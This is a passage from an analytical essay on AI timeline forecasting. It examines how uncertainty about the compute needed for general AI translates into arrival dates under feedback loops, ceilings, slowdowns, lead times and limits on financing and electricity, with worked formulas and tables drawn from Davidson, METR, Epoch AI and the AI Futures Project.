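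In GATE the loop is less direct. AI automates tasks throughout the economy, output rises, and society invests part of the extra output in chips and research. The model measures research input in money and leaves out AI's direct contribution as a researcher. Doubling the research budget buys much less than twice the effective labour, so $\lambda$ falls from 0.4 to 0.14. GATE starts with algorithmic efficiency roughly doubling each year. By the condition above, research spending would have to grow about fivefold a year to maintain that pace, so any lasting acceleration has to come largely from chips. Hardware research has a $\phi$ of only 0.077, which makes its progress much easier to sustain.

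### Two places where the acceleration can start

Suppose that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until AI can do enough research to matter, and by four orders of magnitude a year from then on. If the requirement is $D$ orders of magnitude above today's effective compute and the acceleration starts at $s$, the number of years until the crossing is

$$T = s + \frac{D-s}{4}.$$

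The acceleration might start at a fixed level of effective compute, say three orders of magnitude above today's, regardless of the requirement. It might instead start at a fixed fraction of the requirement, say one ten-thousandth, in which case $s = D - 4$.

| Requirement, orders of magnitude above today | Years with no acceleration | Years if acceleration starts at a fixed level | Years if it starts at a fixed fraction of the requirement |
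|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

If the acceleration starts at a fixed level of compute, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds three months, so requirements that differ by a factor of a million are met 18 months apart. If it starts at a fixed fraction of the requirement, every date comes three years earlier than under steady growth, but the same requirements are still met six years apart.

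Effective compute grows equally fast at the crossing in both cases, so the $1/g$ rule needs a correction. Let $x(t,r)$ be the base-ten logarithm of effective compute at time $t$ when the logarithm of the requirement is $r$. Differentiating the crossing condition $x(t^*,r) = r$ gives

$$\frac{dt^*}{dr} = \frac{1}{g}\left(1 - \frac{\partial x}{\partial r}\right).$$

The new term is the change in effective compute at a given date when the requirement rises. This term is zero if the acceleration starts at a fixed level of effective compute. If the acceleration starts at a fixed fraction of the requirement, raising the requirement by one order of magnitude delays the start by a year. Effective compute at the old crossing date is then three orders of magnitude lower than it would have been, so the requirement is met $(1+3)/4$, or one, year later.

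Davidson's model and GATE both resemble the second case. In Davidson's model, automation reaches 20% at one ten-thousandth of the requirement. In GATE, automation stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches a chosen fraction of the requirement, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. Raising the requirement in either model delays the whole schedule of automation.

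In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest and, unless the user switches on uncertainty, knows in advance how much effective compute each level of automation takes. A lower requirement brings the rewards sooner and may encourage the planner to invest more from the start. In that case, growth before automation begins also depends on the requirement, and an extra order of magnitude could add even more time than in the example.

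The two-stage example also reproduces a trade-off that Davidson found by experimenting with the model. If the requirement stays the same but the gap narrows enough to shorten the passage from 20% to 100% automation by two years, full automation arrives three years later, because AI starts helping later. In a two-stage model, these figures imply that growth is 2.5 times as fast after AI starts helping as before, which matches the factor by which automation shortened the passage in Davidson's simulations.

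Which case is closer to the truth depends on why the requirement is uncertain. If all cognitive work might be harder for AI than it looks, a higher requirement probably means that AI research is harder to automate too, which delays the speed-up. If the doubt is only about work unlike AI research, such as running a business for years with little feedback, AI could start speeding up its own development at the same level of effective compute however hard that other work turned out to be. Davidson makes the related point that for the world to reach 2060 without general AI, it would also have to reach 2040 without any AI good enough to bring general AI within a couple of decades.

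Davidson doesn't think that the gap stays the same size either. Today's AI is well short of 20% automation, so a low requirement leaves little room for a wide gap. With the median requirement at $10^{36}$ FLOP, Davidson gave a 50% chance that the passage from 20% to 100% would take less than three years. With a median of $10^{31}$, the chance rose to about 70%. If the gap widens by $w$ orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude added to the requirement, the delay becomes

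$$\frac{dT}{dD} = \frac{1-w}{g_1} + \frac{w}{g_2},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the growth rates before and after the start. A $w$ of zero gives the fixed fraction, and a $w$ of one gives the fixed level. Kokotajlo suggested lowering the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP and the gap from four orders of magnitude to two, which makes $w$ about 0.3. At the growth rates in the example, each order of magnitude would then cost about nine months instead of twelve.

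Davidson gives another argument for moving the later dates closer. If general AI is hard to train, the world will have accumulated enough chips by the mid-2030s to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing AI. Developers could use them to get better results from each system, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. Davidson thought this could easily bring general AI forward by about five years if the requirement is $10^{36}$ FLOP, and by more if it is higher.

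### Davidson's model with newer data

In 2025, John Crox recalculated Davidson's model with two changes, one of which was to the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson's settings had it growing about 2.5x a year, while Epoch AI's data on training compute and algorithms implied about 12x.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement for full automation. Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that training them had taken about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP. In Davidson's schedule, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute. Starting from 2.5%, this puts full automation at $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, 3.7 orders of magnitude below Davidson's $10^{36}$.

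The dates in the table are for AI that can do all economic tasks, including physical ones.

| Growth of effective compute | Requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP | Requirement of $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's settings, about 2.5x a year | 2040 | 2032 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI's data, about 12x a year | late 2034 | late 2028 | 1.6 |

Under steady growth of 2.5x a year, each order of magnitude would add 2.5 years, so the feedback loop shortens the delay by only a few months in the first row. In the second row, each order of magnitude adds more than the 0.9 years it would under steady growth of 12x a year, probably because growth doesn't stay at 12x. Davidson's model caps the share of the world's AI chips that developers can use for training. In the original settings, developers reach that cap in about 2029, and the raw FLOP of the largest training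 run then grows only about 25% a year. A simulation that finishes in 2028 avoids most of such a slowdown, but one that continues to 2034 doesn't.

Making both changes to the original settings moves the start of the acceleration, when AI reaches 20% automation, from 2036 to 2026, and moves the end from 2040 to late 2028. The earlier start accounts for most of the change in the end date, as expected in a model with a fixed-fraction start.

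Crox's headline date was 2030, later than the date in the bottom right cell of the table, because it is the mean of three scenarios. Full automation arrives in 2026, which is almost over, in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 in the conservative one.

The size of the gap from 1% to 100% matters more than the estimate of 2.5%, although the estimate looks like the weakest part of the calculation. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, and on Davidson's schedule that range changes the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The gap was 4.5 orders of magnitude in the aggressive scenario and eight in the conservative one. Observing today's AI helps to locate roughly the start of the automation schedule, but is much less informative about its end.

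### A requirement inferred from time horizons

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 also contains a feedback loop, but it estimates the compute requirement differently. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading developer. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, benchmark results are now better evidence of the requirement than comparisons with the brain. The model extrapolates the past relationship between time horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute would produce a horizon long enough for an automated coder.

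The schedule of automation then has to match the forecasters' estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and reach 100% of coding tasks at the requirement. A higher requirement therefore stretches the schedule instead of moving all of it. In the two-stage example, this means the acceleration starts a fixed share of the way to the requirement. If that share is three sevenths, each order of magnitude added to the requirement delays arrival by 0.57 years, compared with 0.25 years for a fixed level and one year for a fixed fraction.

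The model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. This mainly affects the estimate of how much effective compute is required. For example, Lifland has defended a threshold of about 130 years of work, which an AI with a one-hour horizon needs 18 doublings to reach. If every doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute, the AI needs nine more orders of magnitude. If the first doubling takes half an order of magnitude and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, it needs just over four.

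The date of the automated coder is therefore sensitive to this parameter. A reader who set it to neutral, so that every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, got 2042. With Kokotajlo's other settings, the neutral value delays the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, although a faster current doubling time of about four months brings it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A forecast with a feedback loop is thus still sensitive to the compute requirement, and here the uncertainty about that requirement enters through the parameter that converts time horizons into compute.

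A commenter questioned whether this parameter should affect the date at all. Time horizons may rise sharply as AI approaches the level of the best people, but that could reflect how METR's scale relates to ability and needn't mean that AI can replace programmers with less compute. One of the forecasters answered that a very long time horizon is direct evidence of an automated coder. This is reasonable if the same threshold is right for every shape of curve. But Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep the same threshold when switching to an exponential curve, because the switch changes what a given horizon means. If the threshold should be lower for flatter curves, the true uncertainty is smaller than the gap between 2029 and 2034 suggests.

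The feedback loop is weaker than in the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Smaller benefits from AI's help with research accounted for about two of those five years. In the older model, permanently doubling the speed of research with AI made algorithms permanently improve twice as fast, which left out the increasing difficulty that $\phi$ measures. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and including the computing power that experiments need added about another. Changes to other settings, mostly for time horizons, added the remaining year.

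After coding, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI does all the research, better taste alone can sustain an acceleration if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This happened in 38% of Lifland's simulations. In the median case, without more chips or better coding, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Whether taste can sustain an acceleration matters more for how quickly AI surpasses people after automating research than for when it automates research.

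### A simpler model without time horizons

METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It starts from an estimate that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in AI research in January 2026. As effective compute rises, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

The most influential parameters are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute each step in automation takes. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from the middle of the range for January 2026 to 99% automation would take about three to nine orders of magnitude more effective compute.

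That uncertainty has a large effect on the date. The median reaches 2036 only if the step from 50% to 73% takes more than 37 times as much effective compute. In that case, 99% automation would take about 1.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute than at the middle of the range, and would arrive three or four years later. Each order of magnitude therefore adds roughly two years, even though AI is speeding up research throughout. Slower automation also means less help from AI along the way, and METR assumes that growth in chips and research staff slows from 2029. METR concludes that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In its own model, later dates require both slow automation and rapidly increasing difficulty.

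### Coding speed-ups and revenue as anchors

In 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its model to include two other ways of estimating the requirement for an automated coder. The group considered time horizons a weak basis because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about whether horizons accelerate as effective compute grows.

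The group's preferred new anchor is how much AI speeds up programmers at leading developers. The simplest version subtracts one from the speed-up, because a speed-up of one means AI makes no difference, and assumes the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x at the time, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20x for an automated coder. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

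This approach makes the threshold less important. The full model puts an automated coder at a speed-up of about 32x instead of 20x, which adds less than four months. It is harder to know how much AI speeds up coding now. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4x. With his doubling time, the wait in months would be:

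| Speed-up today | Automated coder at 20x | Automated coder at 32x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | 48 |
| 2x | 21 | 25 |
| 4x | 13 | 17 |

METR found in an earlier study that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Kokotajlo allowed for this in choosing 2x. A constant bias would affect the estimated level of the speed-up more than the doubling time. But the reported speed-up could grow faster than the real one if people give AI more and more tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

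The other new anchor is revenue. In the model, the leading AI developer's annual revenue grows exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo's estimates gave nearly the same date for the automated coder with all three anchors. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement also answers the criticism that the earlier model's date depended entirely on an arbitrary acceleration in time horizons. If his date had depended on that, replacing time horizons with coding speed-ups or revenue should have changed it.

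But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The same person chose the inputs for all three and already had a view about the date. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple speed-up model before he set his own parameters for it. He and Kokotajlo still disagreed by about as many years as before, so the additional anchors hadn't settled which inputs to use.

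The three anchors also share the rest of the model, which uses projections of chips, staff and research progress to turn each anchor's amount of effective compute into a date. If effective compute grows more slowly than those projections imply, all three dates are too early.

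## Slowing growth and ceilings: when the requirement decides the date

Effective compute can fall short of a projection in two ways, which affect a forecast differently. It can approach a ceiling and never reach some requirements, or it can keep growing at a lower rate, so that it eventually reaches every requirement but takes much longer to reach the high ones.

### Growth towards a ceiling

Logistic growth is the usual formula for the first case. Let $K$ be the ceiling and $g_0$ the growth rate far below it, in orders of magnitude a year. As effective compute $E$ uses up the room below the ceiling, its growth rate falls:

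$$x'(t) = g_0\left(1 - \frac{E}{K}\right).$$

By the $1/g$ rule, the delay per order of magnitude at a requirement $R$ is

$$\frac{dt^*}{dr} = \frac{1}{g_0\,(1 - R/K)}.$$

The delay is twice its early value when the requirement $R$ is half the ceiling $K$, and ten times its early value when $R$ is 90% of $K$. It grows without limit as $R$ approaches $K$, and if $R$ is above $K$, compute never reaches it.

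This makes the slowdown sound longer than it is. Only a twentieth of an order of magnitude separates 90% of the ceiling from the ceiling itself, so the very long delays have almost no room to add up. Solving the equation gives the crossing date:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{g_0}\left[\log_{10}\frac{R}{E_0} + \log_{10}\frac{K - E_0}{K - R}\right],$$

where $E_0$ is today's effective compute. The first term is the time that exponential growth would take, and the second is the extra time due to the ceiling. With $g_0$ at one order of magnitude a year and a ceiling far above today's level, the numbers are:

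| Requirement as a share of the ceiling | Years per order of magnitude | Extra time compared with exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 2 days |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 or 3 weeks |
| 50% | 2 | 4 months |
| 90% | 10 | 1 year |
| 99% | 100 | 2 years |
| over 100% | no crossing | never arrives |

A forecaster who is unsure of the requirement by many orders of magnitude can therefore ignore the slowdown in growth before the ceiling and focus on the probability that the requirement lies below it. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above today's level, and the ceiling is six orders above that level. General AI then has a 60% chance of ever arriving, almost all of it within the first seven years. Doubling the growth rate would halve the time until arrival but leave the 60% unchanged. Raising the ceiling tenfold would increase the chance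 to 70% and barely move the early dates.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is either. If the logarithms of the requirement and the ceiling are independent and normally distributed, with medians $m_R$ and $m_K$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_K$, the probability of a crossing is

$$P(R < K) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_K - m_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_K^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put the median ceiling three orders of magnitude above the median requirement, with standard deviations of three for the requirement and two for the ceiling. The probability is 80%. If research cut the uncertainty about the requirement to one order of magnitude without moving its median, the probability would rise to 91%. With the median ceiling three orders of magnitude below the median requirement, the same research would lower it from 20% to 9%. Under steady growth,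 becoming more or less sure of the requirement left the median date alone. Under a ceiling it changes the chance that general AI arrives at all, in addition to any chance that no amount of compute would be enough.

### Growth that continues at a lower speed

If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years and by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year after that, it reaches a requirement three orders of magnitude away in three years. A requirement five orders away takes eight years, and one seven orders away takes 16. Every requirement is eventually reached, but each order of magnitude beyond the fourth takes four years instead of one.

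If the probability is again spread evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude of compute, the chance of arrival is ten percentage points a year for four years and 2.5 points a year for the following 24. The median is eight years away, but general AI has a 40% chance of arriving within four years and a 10% chance of taking more than 24 years. A forecast can therefore consistently include both a high chance of general AI soon and a long tail.

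The median of such a forecast can also get further away as time passes. If four years go by and general AI hasn't arrived, the requirement must lie in the upper six orders of magnitude. The median is then 12 more years away, compared with eight at the start. Somebody who keeps moving their date later may be doing so because of a slowdown they expected all along.

For the high requirements, the arrival date depends heavily on when growth slows. Each additional year of fast growth covers an order of magnitude that would take four years at the slower rate, so it brings every later crossing forward by three years.

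*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, describes a real case roughly like this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on chips with a combined speed of about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about $10^{21}$ in 2026, a growth rate of about 3.5x a year. The post forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that repeating the scaling of the six years since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If the slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall to about 1.4x or 1.5x a year. These figures leave out better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the slowdown, the growth rate of effective compute would fall by only about two fifths on the same scale.

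### When algorithms slow down with compute

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips might also slow the progress of algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on that link. In their model, AI's time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithms improve by the standard growth equation that Davidson's model and GATE also use, but the only research input is the computing power that a developer spends on experiments. Algorithmic efficiency then settles into growing $\lambda/\phi$ times as fast as experimental compute. If experiments and training each take a constant share of the developer's compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is

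$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right) g_C.$$

Here $g_C$ is the growth rate of the developer's research compute, and $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. More compute raises the horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires $\gamma$ to be constant. If $\gamma$ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

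If $\gamma$ is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when both compute and horizon are on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models that come in several sizes, inferring most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Once they allowed for differences in level between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they corrected for models that had trained on too much or too little text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The points covered about four orders of magnitude but flattened a little at the top, and two families are a small sample. The researchers don't call the evidence decisive.

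The forecast combines an estimate of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the company's spending projections to 2030. On those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the forecast, this slowdown delays an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and one that completes them 80% of the time by seven years, compared with continuing the trend.

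The harder milestone suffers more because more of the way to it lies after the slowdown. If growth becomes $k$ times slower at date $s$, a milestone that would have come at a later date $T$ comes late by

$$(k - 1)(T - s).$$

If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that would have come one year after the slowdown arrives two years late, and one that would have come three years after it arrives six years late. Slower growth also makes disagreements about the threshold matter more. The 80-fold gap between Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds for a superhuman coder amounts to less than four years at METR's long-run doubling time, but eleven years if each doubling takes three times as long.

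Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only research input. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge this and present the forecast as valid only until such a loop begins. Adding human researchers as a second input changes little. With estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI systems doing research would grow much faster than OpenAI's staff did.

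However, the data flatten at the top, which weakly suggests that $\gamma$ falls with scale. When the researchers let it fall, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

A more basic problem is the premise that horizons have grown at a constant rate. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, which is close to the old trend for training runs, so extra compute can't explain the change. Either $\gamma$ rose or something outside the model sped up the growth. The faster pace also undermines the headline delay. Going from METR's 14-hour figure of 2026 to a month of work, or 167 hours, takes about a year at the recent pace, so an AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive before the slowdown starts. The model would then be more informative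 about horizons of years than about horizons of a month.

### Lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow even if investors remained enthusiastic. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase in compute, and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, than to pay for a thousandfold increase based on today's results. Each tenfold increase takes longer than the last because it requires building something bigger first.

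| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

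One estimate, offered as a best guess, is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. If that pace continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay it until around 2035.

A simple rule reproduces both dates. Suppose that a 2.2-fold increase takes one year today, and an additional year for each order of magnitude by which the stock has grown since. After $D$ orders of magnitude the growth rate is then $g_0/(1+D)$, with $g_0 = 0.34$, and the total time is

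$$T = \frac{D + D^2/2}{g_0}.$$

From 15 billion dollars to a trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, which takes 5.3 years at steady growth and 10.2 years under the rule. This curve has no ceiling, and it doesn't settle at a second steady speed either. The first order of magnitude takes 4.4 years, the second 7.3 and the third 10.2. (These are orders of magnitude of money. Cheaper chips and better algorithms come on top.)

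Edelman and Ho considered several objections. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is normal. Investors may learn to judge returns before a model is on sale, and a government could pay for everything up front. They also allowed that lead times might lengthen only half as fast, which under the simple rule brings the trillion-dollar cluster forward by about two and a half years. They expected training runs to avoid the slowdown for a year or two, because developers could give training a larger share of their chips.

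A year later, the slowdown hasn't shown up in the leading developers' spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Construction has also been faster than expected. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site to open in late 2029 or 2030, but according to a schedule Epoch AI published in June 2026, it will become the most powerful data centre in the world in January 2028.

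The same schedule, however, contains a hint of slower growth. The record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But after xAI's second Colossus site, which is due to set a record in July 2026, no site is due to set a new one until October 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft also cut its planned spending for 2026 by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut is about 3% of its budget, so it is stronger evidence that lead times exist than that they are limiting growth.

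### Chips, money and electricity

Developers can get around lead times for a while by taking over chips that others have already ordered. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site from xAI, a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates held and Anthropic grew as fast as OpenAI, a combined share of 20% would reach 80% within five years.

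Newer figures shorten that period. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total grows 2.5x a year while the two companies keep growing fourfold, they will have 80% of it in about three years, around 2029. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

The industry could make more if its customers spent more, and spending is still rising quickly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over 210 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at 84% more than a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market researchers TrendForce expect nine large cloud companies to invest 957 billion dollars in 2026, up 106%, and over 1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%. Spending would then be growing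 more slowly in percentage terms, but still far too fast to call a plateau. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a 60% increase in spending would buy roughly 2.1 times as much new compute. It may buy less, because EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to higher equipment costs.

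Compute can't keep growing at that rate for long, however. Investment in AI is already close to 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have absorbed the rest of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, and four doublings would take it to 16% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Even if the whole world did nothing but build data centres, spending could grow only about a hundredfold. Of the limits on compute, this is the closest to a true ceiling, but it applies only to spending, and chips and algorithms could still improve.

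Whether investors will pay for the next tenfold increase is less clear. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that five large technology companies were on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends on borrowing. The Information reports the view that capital, rather than compute, is becoming the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost up to 50 billion dollars, and the consultancy McKinsey projects demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of about 7 trillion dollars.

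Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least about the near future, citing one large project. Anthropic announced a 50-billion-dollar expansion in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was running below 9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly all of the 50 billion. On 30 billion dollars of the debt, which is most of it, the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest. Investors lent another 4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5%, so they will lend against Anthropic's future revenue alone, but at a higher interest rate and in smaller amounts. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028, around twenty times the first deal. But a supplier's guarantees are worth less the more of them it gives, so the first deal's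 success is only moderate evidence that financing on that scale will succeed.

Weak demand isn't the problem in 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies that rent out chips have customers lined up for years, even as analysts trim their spending forecasts.

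Opinions differ more about electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats it as the tightest constraint on American computing. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest American grid operator, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists an analysis arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and the largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

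Power seems manageable now but likely to be a serious constraint by the end of the decade. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in late 2025, and chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. For compute to grow 2.5x a year, power has to grow about 1.8x a year, reaching around 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If the world builds only the 156 gigawatts McKinsey projects, compute can grow about 1.9x a year. According to a forecast reported by Modern Power Systems, a single training run could by then need more than 4 gigawatts, over twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

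Longer training runs have also increased training compute, but this source of growth has a fixed limit that more investment cannot remove. Runs have become about 1.4x longer each year, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Extending a run beyond about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Without further lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 3.6x a year to about 2.6x, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

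### Dates under a slowdown in 2029

Several of these limits begin to constrain growth between 2027 and 2030, but none stops it completely. The table below shows how they could change the crossing dates. Effective compute grows 10.7x a year until the start of 2029, as in the earlier calculation with measured growth rates, and then slows. Training compute then grows 2.5x a year if developers can expand only as fast as recent chip production, or 1.3x if spending is flat and only better chips add compute. (Flat spending would still enlarge the stock of chips faster than this for some years, so 1.3x is the eventual rate.) Algorithms either keep improving threefold a year or slow in proportion to compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The three requirements are Cotra's medium-horizon median and figures two and four orders of magnitude higher.

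| Training compute from 2029 | Algorithms from 2029 | Years per order of magnitude | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 3x a year | 1.0 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 2.5x a year | 3x a year | 1.1 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 2.5x a year | slow in proportion | 1.4 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.3x a year | 3x a year | 1.7 | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 |
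| 1.3x a year | slow in proportion | 4.7 | 2035 | 2044 | 2054 |

A forecaster who can't choose between the lowest and highest of these requirements is unsure of the arrival date by about four years with no slowdown and by 19 years in the last row. The rows between them are much closer to the first. The uncertainty grows little if spending can no longer outgrow the chip industry, and by only a few years if spending is flat but algorithms keep improving as before. The requirement largely determines the date only when spending stalls and algorithmic progress also slows.

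The second of those conditions is harder to judge. Developers have never had to find better algorithms while their computing power grew by only 30% a year, so there is no past data on how much that would slow them. If AI does much of the research by 2029, it could also make up for scarce experiments, which would bring the last row closer to the others.

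## When the requirement may not be an amount of compute

All the growth curves so far lead to general AI if effective compute rises high enough, which assumes that some finite amount would suffice with methods like today's. If no amount would, faster growth in compute would only let developers discover this sooner.

### A cap on the probability

Let $q$ be the probability that current methods, even with steady refinement, would never produce general AI at any scale. If they can produce it, let $F(t)$ be the chance that effective compute has reached the requirement by date $t$. If they can't, let $N(t)$ be the chance that by then somebody has found a method that works and can afford to use it. The probability of arrival by date $t$ is then

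$$P(T \le t) = (1-q)\,F(t) + q\,N(t).$$

Unless somebody finds a new method, the second term is zero and the probability can never exceed $1-q$. A forecaster who puts $q$ at 30% can't go above 70% for any date, however fast compute grows.

A higher $q$ also delays the median, which is the $0.5/(1-q)$ quantile of the arrival dates in cases where compute is enough. The table is for the case where nobody finds a new method and the logarithm of the requirement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

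| $q$ | Highest possible probability | Delay to the median at 10.7x growth a year | Delay at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 80% | 0.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 70% | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 40% | 60% | 2.8 years | 7.3 years |
| over 50% | under 50% | no median | no median |

When compute grows fast, moderate doubts about current methods barely move the median arrival date, but they affect the later dates in the forecast much more. Suppose $q$ is 30% and researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding a method that works. In half of the cases where current methods fail, the discovery takes more than 23 years, regardless of how fast compute grows.

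Cotra's model has a similar cap. It reserves 10% for requirements above all the anchors, so it can't give more than 90% by 2100. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative version gave 60% by that date, her best guess gave 80%, and her aggressive version reached the 90% cap.

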